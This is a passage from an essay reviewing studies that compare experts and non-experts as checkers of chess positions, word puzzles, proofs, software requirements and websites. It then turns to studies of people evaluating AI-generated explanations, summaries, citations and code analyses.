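All the players looked for something better after they saw the smothered mate, and those who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded, typically for less than ten seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked players' eye movements and found that the first idea kept drawing their attention to information that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. An instruction to "read it again carefully" may therefore help less than one would hope.

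These problems differ from a flawed explanation because the smothered mate does win the game. Players who chose it had found a correct answer, only a longer one than necessary. When the smothered mate did not work, all the players noticed. An expert would probably also notice if an AI system applied a standard method where it obviously fails.

The third chess experiment comes closer to a checking error. Twelve specialists in a particular line of play saw a position in which a standard plan worked, then one in which the placement of a single bishop ruled it out. In the last position the bishop was still in the bad place, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it, and the other seven specialists did not. Most of the players thought of the plan and rejected it. They applied a normally correct rule to an exception, much as a pharmacist might give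 the grapefruit advice to a patient taking a statin that grapefruit doesn't affect. No weaker players took part, but someone who had never learned the plan seems unlikely to have done better.

### Baseball fans and word puzzles

People with less knowledge did better in a series of experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Wiley. Participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

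Some of her puzzles were designed to mislead people who know baseball. One showed "plate", then "broken", then "shot", and the answer was "glass". "Plate" suggests "home plate", the base where the batter stands, and "broken home" is also a phrase, but "shot" doesn't go with "home". Because the words appeared one at a time, a baseball fan could settle on "home" several seconds before finding out that it was wrong.

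In Wiley (1997), *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, 24 students took the test. In a second experiment, 20 of the 40 volunteers did the puzzles under the same conditions.

| Puzzles solved | Less baseball knowledge | More baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral puzzles, first experiment | 50% | 50% |
| Misleading puzzles, first experiment | 40% | 15% |
| Neutral puzzles, second experiment | 53% | 64% |
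| Misleading puzzles, second experiment | 46% | 27% |

The groups were about equally good at puzzles in general, so the fans' knowledge of baseball probably caused their trouble with the misleading ones. As a further check, Wiley had the other 20 volunteers memorise phrases that included the misleading answers before they started. People who knew little about baseball then solved only 32% of the misleading puzzles. Memorising the phrases made no clear difference to the fans, presumably because they already had the wrong answers in mind.

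It was hard to get the fans to drop those answers. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, report that warning people not to use their baseball knowledge did not help. A break before a second attempt helped people who knew less about baseball, but it helped the fans only if they received hints about the solution during it.

These experiments are some of the clearest evidence that knowledge can put people at a disadvantage, but they have weaknesses as a guide to expert reviewers. Wiley's "high-knowledge" group included everyone who correctly answered at least 15 of 45 baseball questions, and the highest score in either experiment was 33. Many of these people were fairly ordinary fans. Bilalić and colleagues also object that even a real baseball expert isn't an expert in word puzzles. They argue that a fair test must stay within the field where people gained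 their skill, as the chess experiments did.

The effect may also be less reliable than the first results suggested. Ricks, Turley-Ames and Wiley (2006), in *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on a Remote Associates Task*, gave the puzzles to about 115 students. Those who knew more about baseball again seemed to do worse on the misleading puzzles, but the difference was not statistically significant.

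Wiley and Jolly then had people solve the puzzles in pairs. Pairs with one fan and one non-fan solved about eight of the ten misleading puzzles, while pairs of fans and pairs of non-fans each solved about six. With only seven pairs of each kind, the mixed pairs' advantage over pairs of fans was not statistically significant. In the mixed pairs, the fan and the non-fan each gave about half of the correct answers, so the non-fan did not simply supply what the fan had missed. Pairs that included a fan were more likely to say the baseball answer out loud, and Wiley and Jolly suggest that hearing it may have helped the fan see that it was wrong.

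### Exact wording and new rules

*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reviews several other experiments in which less knowledgeable people did better, at tasks closer to reading a text. Arkes and Freedman (1984) asked people to read a story about baseball and later identify its exact sentences. People who knew the game well were more likely than novices to wrongly choose sentences that paraphrased the story or followed from it. Similarly, expert programmers were worse than novices at recognising programs they had analysed. Expert radiologists remembered unusual features of X-rays better than novices did, but were worse at recognising the normal X-rays they had seen.

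Castel and colleagues (2007) found a related error in recall. Experts remembered more from their own field, but they also "remembered" items they had never been shown. Castel and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to reconstruct what they saw, and then struggle to tell the reconstruction from the original.

*The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* disputes the idea that experts' memory is worse. In its first experiment, people tried to recognise logos they had seen earlier. They said "seen before" more often for logos from their own field, whether or not the experiment had included them. They remembered these logos as well as others, but had trouble telling whether a logo was familiar from the experiment or from everyday life. In a second experiment, which used new photographs of games, experts recognised photographs from their own field better than others.

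The memory experiments are relevant to checking whether a source supports a claim. Suppose a pharmacist reads the abstract of a drug trial and then an AI summary that adds a real side effect that isn't in the abstract. The pharmacist may think the abstract mentioned it, because they already know about it. A layperson has no such memory to confuse with the abstract. Unlike people in the experiments, though, the pharmacist can reread the abstract. Their disadvantage might disappear if the review process required them to point to the supporting sentence.

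An experiment on tax law tested how well people use the information in a text, which is even closer to what a checker does. According to Wiley, Marchant, Robinson, Anderson and Schadewald (1991) had accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly, even though they were working in their own field and had all the information they needed in front of them.

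An AI would make a similar error if it quoted a new tax rule and then claimed a deduction the rule forbids. The error is visible in the text, but an accountant who has claimed that deduction hundreds of times might be the most likely to miss it. However, the participants were applying the rule themselves, and an accountant may find it easier to spot someone else's mistake.

Not every result of this kind has held up. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. According to Bilalić and colleagues, a better-controlled replication found that people with more experience handling liquids did better. When Frensch and Sternberg altered the rules of bridge, experts had more trouble than novices adapting to the deeper changes, but they still played the altered game better.

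## Studies of people checking documents, proofs and web pages

Other researchers have studied people checking someone else's work, using mathematical proofs, software specifications and websites. Few participants in the experiments on trivia questions, chess and word puzzles did this kind of checking. Proofs are most like AI explanations, because the reader has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before it.

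### Three tasks in checking a step

Mathematicians leave steps out of their proofs because a proof that spelled out every inference would be too long to read. In 2003, Selden and Selden, who study mathematics education, gave undergraduates an example, an argument meant to show that if the square of a whole number n is divisible by 3, then n is too. It goes roughly as follows. Suppose n² = 3x for some whole number x. Then n × n = 3x, so 3 divides n.

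The argument gives no reason for its last step. The step is true because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of the numbers in it. With 4 in place of 3, the argument reads just as smoothly, but its conclusion is false, because 36 is divisible by 4 and its square root, 6, is not.

Researchers call a reason that licenses a step a *warrant*. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe what a reader has to do when the warrant is missing:

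1. Notice that the step needs a justification.
2. Infer the justification the author had in mind.
3. Judge whether that justification is valid.

The second task invites gap-filling because the reader has to supply a reason that isn't on the page. A mathematician who supplies the theorem about primes will find the step valid. But the author may have believed that any number that divides n × n must also divide n, which is false. If so, the mathematician has approved their own reason and missed the author's mistake. A student or AI system with this false belief would go wrong if the number were 4 instead of 3.

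In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) observed how mathematicians deal with such gaps. He asked eight of them to think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory, which none of them specialised in. Between them, they read 225 statements that needed checking. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't decide on 6. They doubted the other 77 at first and then persuaded themselves, but only 15 times with something close to a proof. They used an informal argument for 33 and examples for 19.

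Some of the examples were rather weak. One mathematician had to decide whether 3ᵃ + 1 always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 if a is even. They tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. Another tested a formula on 8, although the proof was about numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

The mathematicians often approved a step for a reason the author hadn't given, and sometimes for one they would never have accepted in print. This seems to have done little harm, since all eight mathematicians rejected all three arguments that contained clear mistakes.

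All eight also noticed the gap in the argument about 3 and realised that the theorem about primes would fill it. Two accepted the argument, five rejected it, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned. One of them supplied the theorem but complained that the student should have mentioned that 3 is prime. Their responses count against the idea that experts fill gaps without noticing, as the pharmacist was assumed to do with the grapefruit advice.

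Thinking aloud may have made the mathematicians more careful than usual, though. Inglis and Alcock cite research in which people who explained a text to themselves while reading understood it better. Unnoticed gap-filling would also be most likely in the 122 statements that the mathematicians accepted without comment, and a recording of their speech can't reveal it.

### Mathematicians and students with the same proofs

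Inglis and Alcock used a screen with built-in cameras to track the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England, without requiring them to think aloud. Everyone judged the same six purported proofs, including the argument about 3.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| First argument with a clear mistake | 12 | 9 |
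| Second argument with a clear mistake | 12 | 7 |
| Third argument with a clear mistake | 12 | 10 |
| Proof that Selden and Selden considered valid | 5 | 7 |
| Argument about 3 with the missing reason | 7 | 14 |
| Calculus argument with hidden assumptions | 6 | 7 |

On the three arguments with clear mistakes, the mathematicians' detection rate was 100% and the students' was 48%, about the same as chance. The students had done well in mathematics at school and had taken two semesters of university courses that included proofs. People without that training would probably have done no better.

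One of the mistakes required very little mathematics to find. The third argument relies on the claim that any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. But 9 leaves a remainder of 1, and its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Every student could have followed that counterexample, yet eight of the 18 accepted the proof. Non-experts may therefore miss an error that is well within their abilities because they don't think to test the claim.

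The students seem to do better than the mathematicians only on the argument about 3, which they rejected 78% of the time, against 58% for the mathematicians. The gap-filling idea predicts this, but the difference was not close to statistically significant. Students might also have rejected the argument because it is five lines long and doesn't look like much of a proof. If these mathematicians were like those in Weber's study, the ones who accepted the argument had seen the gap and decided it was harmless.

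The eye movements may explain why the mathematicians did better on the clear mistakes. The mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof with the false claim about remainders, they looked back at the previous line especially often when a step needed an unstated reason, and the students did this less. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, and so spent less on the words that connect them. The two groups took about the same time overall.

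Experts spent more effort on the connections between lines, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they missed errors because they skip over gaps. Looking for the unstated reason appears to be part of how they catch mistakes, although eye tracking can't show which reason they found or whether it was the one the author had in mind.

### Trust, and what reviewers say about how they read

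Weber interviewed his eight mathematicians after they had judged the arguments. One, who works in analysis, said they could rely on intuition in that field to tell whether an argument flowed correctly, but had to check every step in number theory. If others do the same, an expert from a neighbouring field might check steps that a specialist would skip, and catch errors the specialist misses. But another said they would probably just believe a proof in an unfamiliar field, at least if it was in print.

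Four said they were quicker to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. One explained that giving every student the benefit of the doubt would make it impossible to finish grading. The effect on reviews of AI output is hard to predict. A reviewer who thinks of an AI system as a weak student will treat an odd step as a mistake, while one who thinks of it as a brilliant colleague may work hard to justify the step, possibly with a reason that the system didn't give.

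In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) identify three strategies that mathematicians use with published proofs, one of which is relying on the authority of earlier readers. This saves a lot of time in research, but it would be a problem on a review panel. A second reviewer who knows that the first has approved an explanation may check it less thoroughly and so be less likely to catch errors the first missed.

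Experts can be wrong about their own reading habits. In one survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked the eyes of ten mathematicians reading papers from their own fields that they had been planning to read. None of them skimmed first. Perhaps the people in the survey meant something slower by "skim", such as a first reading that takes an hour. Even so, an organisation that wants to know how its reviewers check AI output should watch some of them do it as well as ask them.

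### Errors or different standards

The mathematicians in the Loughborough experiment split six to six on the calculus argument, which is meant to show that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x plus a constant. The usual formula for integrating a power of x doesn't work for 1/x, because it would involve dividing by zero. The argument instead applies the formula to powers closer and closer to −1 and works out what the result approaches.

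One mathematician who discussed this argument objected that it doesn't define logarithms and exponentials. Mathematicians often define the logarithm as this integral and derive the other facts from it, so using those facts to find the integral may be circular. Another mathematician thought the argument was probably valid but was uneasy about how many assumptions it left unstated.

The six who accepted it may have overlooked these problems, or they may have noticed them and thought that the author was entitled to assume standard facts. Inglis and Alcock suggest telling these possibilities apart by pointing out the problems, since people who had merely overlooked them should change their minds quickly.

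In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians. The researchers concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

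People who keep to their answer may be applying a different standard, or they may just be stubborn. Pure and applied mathematicians may also have differed because pure mathematicians are better at spotting this kind of gap. But Weber's participants said explicitly that whether the argument about 3 was acceptable depended on whether the class had already proved the theorem about primes, so their judgement is hard to describe as an oversight.

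Despite their disagreements, all the mathematicians in both small experiments rejected the arguments with clear mistakes. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found strong agreement among mathematicians that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about controversial methods, such as drawing a conclusion from a picture, but knew that others might not share their view.

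A comparison of experts with non-experts can depend on whether a missing step counts as a flaw. If researchers classify the argument about 3 as flawed, the students detected the flaw 78% of the time and the mathematicians 58%. If they classify it as sound, the same figures become false alarm rates, and the students look worse. A study of AI explanations would have the same problem unless the researchers told all participants who the explanation was for and what the reader could be expected to know.

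The results also offer an alternative to hiring non-experts. An organisation could add a pure mathematician, who would flag gaps that an applied mathematician lets through and also catch the errors that students miss.

Greiffenhagen (2023), who studied how mathematicians check papers, reports that results are accepted if they stand the test of time and other mathematicians use them. Mathematics therefore doesn't depend on one person's reading. An AI explanation isn't tested in this way when one person reads it and then acts on it.

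### Software inspectors with other degrees

Before programmers build a system, someone usually writes a requirements document describing what it should do. Inspectors then check the document for defects, such as omissions, contradictions and ambiguous wording. A person can find many of these without being able to program.

The suggestion that outsiders might be good at this goes back at least to 1969, when P. Burkinshaw told a NATO conference on software engineering that developers should find "some intelligent ignoramus" to read their documentation and try out the system. Burkinshaw said such a person would notice where the developers had left out essential information, and that ignorance becomes "a rather precious resource" because intelligent people don't stay ignorant for long.

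In the best-known experiment on the question, run at Microsoft, more than 70 professionals inspected a requirements document (Carver, Nagappan and Page, 2008, *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*). Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees. Neither a graduate degree nor previous industry experience made a significant difference. The only kind of experience that clearly helped was writing requirements.

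In *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections* (2014), Albayrak and Carver repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Inspectors with degrees related to software engineering again did worse than the others, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke or specific to Microsoft.

The participants worked for software companies, whatever they had studied, so they weren't simply non-experts, and this result doesn't prove that non-experts make better checkers. More importantly, knowing about computing is different from knowing about the subject of the document. If the document describes a hospital booking system, the domain experts are the people who run hospital bookings. A Microsoft employee with a computer science degree may know as little about that as one with a physics degree.

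Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, make the same distinction. By someone ignorant of the domain, they mean a person who doesn't know the subject of the system but is competent at developing software. They describe the Microsoft experiment as showing that general knowledge of computer science did not improve inspections. That is a narrower claim than saying that ignorance of the subject did. (Niknafs and Berry's own experiments tested teams that were coming up with ideas for requirements, not checking them.)

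Gap-filling might still explain the result. A computer scientist who reads that a system "shall store the user's password" may assume that the system will encrypt it, whereas a person with a history degree may ask whether it will. Alternatively, some degrees may give people more practice in reading prose closely, and Albayrak and Carver found that proficiency in English affected how well people inspected. Companies may also expect more from applicants without the standard degree, so that those they hire are unusually good. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they couldn't assign people to degrees at random.

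People who had written requirements found more defects than others did. This fits poorly with the idea that ignorance is what helps, because these people know more about such documents. They resemble the librarian who catches the misreported drug trial through skill in checking references.

The instructions may also affect these comparisons. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, notes that inspectors vary widely even when they use the same technique. Earlier data gave some indication that very detailed procedures reduced how many defects experienced inspectors found, while less experienced inspectors needed the detail. If that is right, giving everyone on a mixed panel the same checklist could put one group at a disadvantage.

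### What software managers think ignorance is good for

In *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, Mehrotra and Berry asked 40 people in the software industry and research how ignorance of a system's subject affects a long list of tasks. The respondents had managed software development for nine years on average. They rated ignorance as required, helpful, irrelevant, a hindrance or enough to prevent a person from doing each task, then rated knowledge of the subject the same way. The survey assumed that everyone on the project was otherwise good at their job.

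About 80% of respondents thought ignorance was helpful or required for reviewing requirements documents and test plans, and 77% thought so for user manuals. For inspecting code, fixing bugs and finding their causes, the most common answer was that ignorance hindered the work. A user manual has to work for people who don't know the system, so an ignorant reader is close to the intended one, while finding the cause of a bug requires knowing how the system is supposed to behave.

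For requirements documents, the respondents' most common answer was that knowledge of the subject was required and ignorance of it was helpful. Only a team with both informed and ignorant reviewers can provide both, and the respondents did not want the ignorant reviewers to replace the informed ones.

The survey is weak evidence, though. It measured opinions, and the managers may have remembered the occasional newcomer who asked a brilliant question better than the many who asked pointless ones. Mehrotra and Berry also recruited people partly by having respondents pass on the invitation, which may have attracted those who liked the idea. They classified each task by its most common answer, which can make agreement look stronger than it was. For example, high-level software design is listed as a task that ignorance helps, although only 44% of respondents thought ignorance helped and 33% thought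 it was harmful.

### Fact-checkers and historians on unfamiliar websites

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. The participants thought aloud while using live websites and could search the internet freely, whereas people in the studies of proofs and software had to judge a document from its contents alone.

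In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to evaluate articles about bullying on the sites of two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred members, broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on particular groups of pupils. The site has an official-looking logo, and the article includes an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name.

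Another task concerned an article on minimumwage.com arguing that raising American wages to Danish levels would increase food prices and eliminate jobs. According to the site, it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both the site and the institute, but this isn't mentioned on either website.

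| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score for assessing the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score for assessing minimumwage.com before a hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

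The fact-checkers succeeded by reading less of the page in front of them. They used what Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*, which means leaving an unfamiliar site almost at once and opening other pages to find out what people say about it. One fact-checker looked at the College's page for eight seconds before searching for the organisation's name, and soon learned how it began. With that background, the fact-checker returned to the article and recognised its advice that schools should single out no group as possible code for ignoring the bullying of gay pupils.

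Most historians read "vertically", staying on the site and studying it closely. Seven of the ten commented on the College's references, and several took citations of medical journals as a reason to trust the article. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, a book review, quotes Wineburg's explanation that scholarly publishing has safeguards to keep citations reasonably honest, which unfamiliar websites lack. The historians applied a habit that works well in their own profession to websites where it doesn't, much as the chess specialists applied a sound rule to an exception.

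Some of them also lacked basic search skills. One typed the name of minimumwage.com with a space in the middle and got a page of results from the organisation they were trying to investigate. According to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*, fact-checkers were more selective about which links they opened. Two historians did read laterally and left both sites about as quickly as the fact-checkers, so academic training doesn't prevent people from learning the technique.

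The experiment is good evidence that skill in checking can matter more than a doctorate, but weaker evidence that it matters more than knowledge of the subject, because neither group knew much about the topics. Wineburg and McGrew chose historians because they evaluate sources for a living, and the articles were about children's health and labour economics. A paediatrician would probably have recognised the two organisations and not needed to search. Wineburg and McGrew also cite a study by Lucassen and Schraagen (2011), in which people who knew more about cars were better at finding errors in Wikipedia.

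The scores also measured whether people worked out who was behind a site, not whether they could tell if its claims were true. A lobbying firm can publish accurate figures about food prices in Denmark, and finding out who paid for the article doesn't show which figures, if any, are wrong.

Lateral reading would need some adjustment for AI output. A reader can't look up the reputation of an answer that an AI system has just written, but can look up the sources it cites. Suppose the explanation about the drug dose had linked to a report from an "institute" that the manufacturer secretly funds, and had summarised the report correctly. Comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. A librarian who knew no pharmacology could discover the funding by searching for the institute's name. A pharmacist who knew the research could recognise that the report left out the unfavourable trials, which the librarian's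 search might never bring up.

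## Studies in which experts and non-experts grade the same AI output

Participants in the studies of proofs, software documents and websites mostly checked work by other people. In a few recent studies, people judged text from AI models instead. Some gave the same text to experts and laypeople. Others tested only one group, but in enough detail to show what it overlooked.

None of these studies documents an error that a non-expert caught and the experts missed. This is weaker evidence that such errors are rare than it seems, because most of the studies either relied on experts' opinions to decide what counted as an error or never decided.

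### Explanations of loan and diabetes predictions

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They started from conversations in which crowdworkers questioned a chat system about another AI system's predictions, such as whether a person was at high risk of diabetes. The chat system built its answers from fixed templates. For 20 of these exchanges, an OpenAI model wrote a second answer from the same information, with instructions not to invent anything.

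Nine experts (AI researchers and people who work on explaining AI predictions) and 11 laypeople from the researchers' personal networks rated both answers from 1 to 5. To rate factual correctness, they had to compare each answer with the information on the screen and treat anything beyond it as incorrect, however plausible. In principle, the errors were visible in the text, so laypeople should have had some chance of finding them.

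| Average rating for factual correctness | Experts, template | Experts, AI model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Which factors mattered most | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| What would have changed the prediction | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

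Experts rated the AI model's answers as less accurate than the templates, and laypeople rated them as slightly more accurate. The laypeople's preference could easily be chance (p = 0.42), though Feustel and colleagues emphasise the contrast. The two groups gave the AI model's answers almost the same average rating and disagreed mainly about the templates, which laypeople rated almost a full point lower than experts did. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, so laypeople may have marked them down for the writing. If the templates were as accurate as the experts thought, the laypeople's low ratings were closer to false alarms than to catches of real errors.

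The groups did differ about the AI model's explanations of which factors mattered most. The model had to interpret a bar chart whose axis the researchers had flipped to make it easier for laypeople. Although its instructions explained this, the model sometimes followed the usual convention and read the bars the wrong way round. Experts gave these explanations an average of 2.35, the lowest factual rating in the study, even though their knowledge of the convention might have led them to make the same assumption and miss the mistake. Laypeople gave them 3.29 and still tended to prefer them to the templates.

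The ratings are not very reliable, though. A technical fault kept some participants from seeing the charts, and only three experts and four laypeople rated everything. Raters within each group also barely agreed about factual correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.02 and the laypeople 0.04, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated these scores from the three people in each group who agreed most. Nobody independently checked which answers contained errors, so the study measured how accurate the answers seemed. A layperson who gave a 3 may have found a mistake or may have been unsure.

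### Summaries and their source articles

For SummEval (2021), Fabbri and colleagues collected ratings of the same machine-written summaries from experts and crowdworkers. They found almost no correlation between the two sets of ratings, even though rating summaries ought to suit non-experts, because anyone can compare a summary with the original.

Whether an AI judge looks good can depend on who the human raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the same AI judge's ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, but the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article they had read. According to the paper, Freitag and colleagues (2021) found a similar split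 between experts and crowdworkers in machine translation.

People rated the summaries on four qualities, including consistency, which means whether the article supports what the summary says. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts on consistency was −0.35, worse than chance. The experts generally gave high marks for consistency, so some crowdworkers may have noticed unsupported statements that the experts missed. But the crowdworkers hardly distinguished consistency from the other three qualities, which suggests that they weren't checking each statement against the article. Someone would have to check the statements against the articles to find out who was right.

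### What experts and laypeople want from an answer

Ratings don't show what people were looking for. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied this more directly by asking people to write criteria for a good answer. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three tasks in one subject, then read three AI answers to each task and revised or added to the criteria. Five AI models did the same.

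| Task for the AI | What one expert wanted | What one lay user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a breakfast cereal | Less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Every ingredient and all the nutrition facts |
| Advise a woman with Crohn's disease | A fluid target calculated from body weight | A basic definition of the disease and its effects |
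| Advise someone who wants to lose weight | No specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods |
| Respond to a mistake in algebra | A statement that the student divided instead of subtracting | Questions that help the student relearn the method |

Suppose an AI system recommends a cereal with 30% of the daily amount of sugar and clearly lists all the ingredients. The answer would fail the dietitian's test but pass the lay user's. An answer that named a suitable cereal without listing its ingredients would do the opposite, and would leave the reader unable to check the choice. A grader using the lay users' criteria would catch unexplained terms, missing instructions and advice that is hard to follow, but would rarely catch a wrong number or a harmful recommendation. No lay user wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe or whether a mathematical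 concept was correct. The AI models wrote mostly generic criteria, such as that the answer should state the quadratic formula correctly.

If experts fill gaps without noticing, they might forget to ask for reasons. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria asking the AI to justify its advice, while the lay users wrote an average of 0.8 each. But that is only four criteria from five people, and the dietitians wrote as many after reading the answers. In mathematics, teachers and lay users asked for reasons equally often at the start.

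The dietitians were much more likely than the lay users to want the AI to ask follow-up questions, for instance about the person's dietary history. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria of this kind, and the lay users wrote none. Professional training may therefore make people more alert to some missing information.

The split between experts who want correct detail and laypeople who want clarity is also imperfect. After reading the answers, the dietitians each wrote 4.2 criteria on average about making them understandable, compared with 1.8 for the lay users. Experts also contradicted one another. One teacher wanted an explanation of quadratic equations to cover the discriminant, which shows how many solutions an equation has, while another wanted the AI not to describe what the discriminant does.

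None of the themes that Szymanski and colleagues found in the criteria concerned whether an answer contradicts itself or whether its sources support it. An evaluator who relied on either group's criteria could therefore approve the misreported drug trial. The study had no answer key and did not test whether either group's criteria help people find errors. Szymanski and colleagues did find that, after reading the answers, people tended to base their criteria on features the answers already had. They recommend that experts write theirs first.

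### Scientists who didn't check the citations

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied ten scientists and engineers recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system twelve questions about them. The system searched the papers for relevant passages and wrote its answers using Mixtral, a small open model that is now outdated.

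The scientists thought aloud as they read the answers and pointed out any problems, then reviewed them again using a checklist of 34 questions. They decided for themselves what counted as an error, and few people were likely to be better qualified to say what the papers meant.

Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed that the AI had misunderstood something in a paper, eight caught wrong details, and five noticed that an answer contradicted itself, so they didn't generally overlook errors visible in the text. But only one deliberately checked the citations. Others found citation errors by chance, including a scientist who saw mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, eight scientists found false citation details, according to the paper's table of results, although only five are named in its text.

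A non-expert could catch many errors of this kind. In an earlier stage of the research, the system invented journal names and authors, cited page 13 of a ten-page article, and referred to table 19 in a paper with four tables. Anyone who opened the article or looked it up in a library database could find these errors without understanding the science. A non-expert would find it harder to catch the system's misreading of "BVI noise". It took "BVI" to mean "boundary value problem", but in helicopter noise research the abbreviation stands for "blade vortex interaction".

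Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested no non-experts in this part of the study, so we don't know whether non-experts would have checked the citations. The researchers suggest that the scientists didn't know how often AI systems invent citations, and that checking them takes a lot of effort in a two-hour session. A layperson might skip the task for the same reasons. The researchers also counted how many scientists noticed each kind of error, but not how many errors the scientists missed, so the study doesn't give a detection rate.

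The checklist helped several scientists find wrong citations on their own, although they found it tiring to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that software could compare citations with digital libraries. Hiring a librarian to check citations might still save time and money if it freed the scientists to look for errors that only they could recognise.

The earlier stage came closer to comparing experts with a non-expert. Two scientists wrote feedback on 68 answers about their own papers. They and a specialist in language technology then labelled the problems. Of the 49 labels, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15, and only the specialist used 14, which included references to the wrong equation and an invented table. But the specialist was labelling the scientists' feedback, and each label describes a kind of problem, so these figures don't mean that the specialist caught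 14 errors the scientists had missed.

### Marketing staff who judged data analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) reports a study of ten evaluators who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model wrote code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company, then explained its methods and results in plain language. The participants saw only the explanations, which the researchers had corrected where they did not match the code.

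Virk and Liu gave participants good reason to look for flaws. They warned that the AI often made mistakes, asked participants to restate its methods in their own words, and offered the three who did best a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

Together, the participants reported 79 flaws, 72% of which involved technical content. People who can't program could therefore find fault with a technical method, but they didn't do so reliably. Many flaws were spotted by just one person, and everyone missed some of the serious ones. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Only half of the participants reported this problem, although noticing it requires no knowledge of statistics.

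The participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays. This seems to conflict with the idea that non-experts notice gaps that experts fill in. The participants were non-experts in data science, but they worked in marketing and presumably knew that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu think the participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting.

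Some of their objections were wrong. A real estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for building it, which would usually leave too little data to build a good model.

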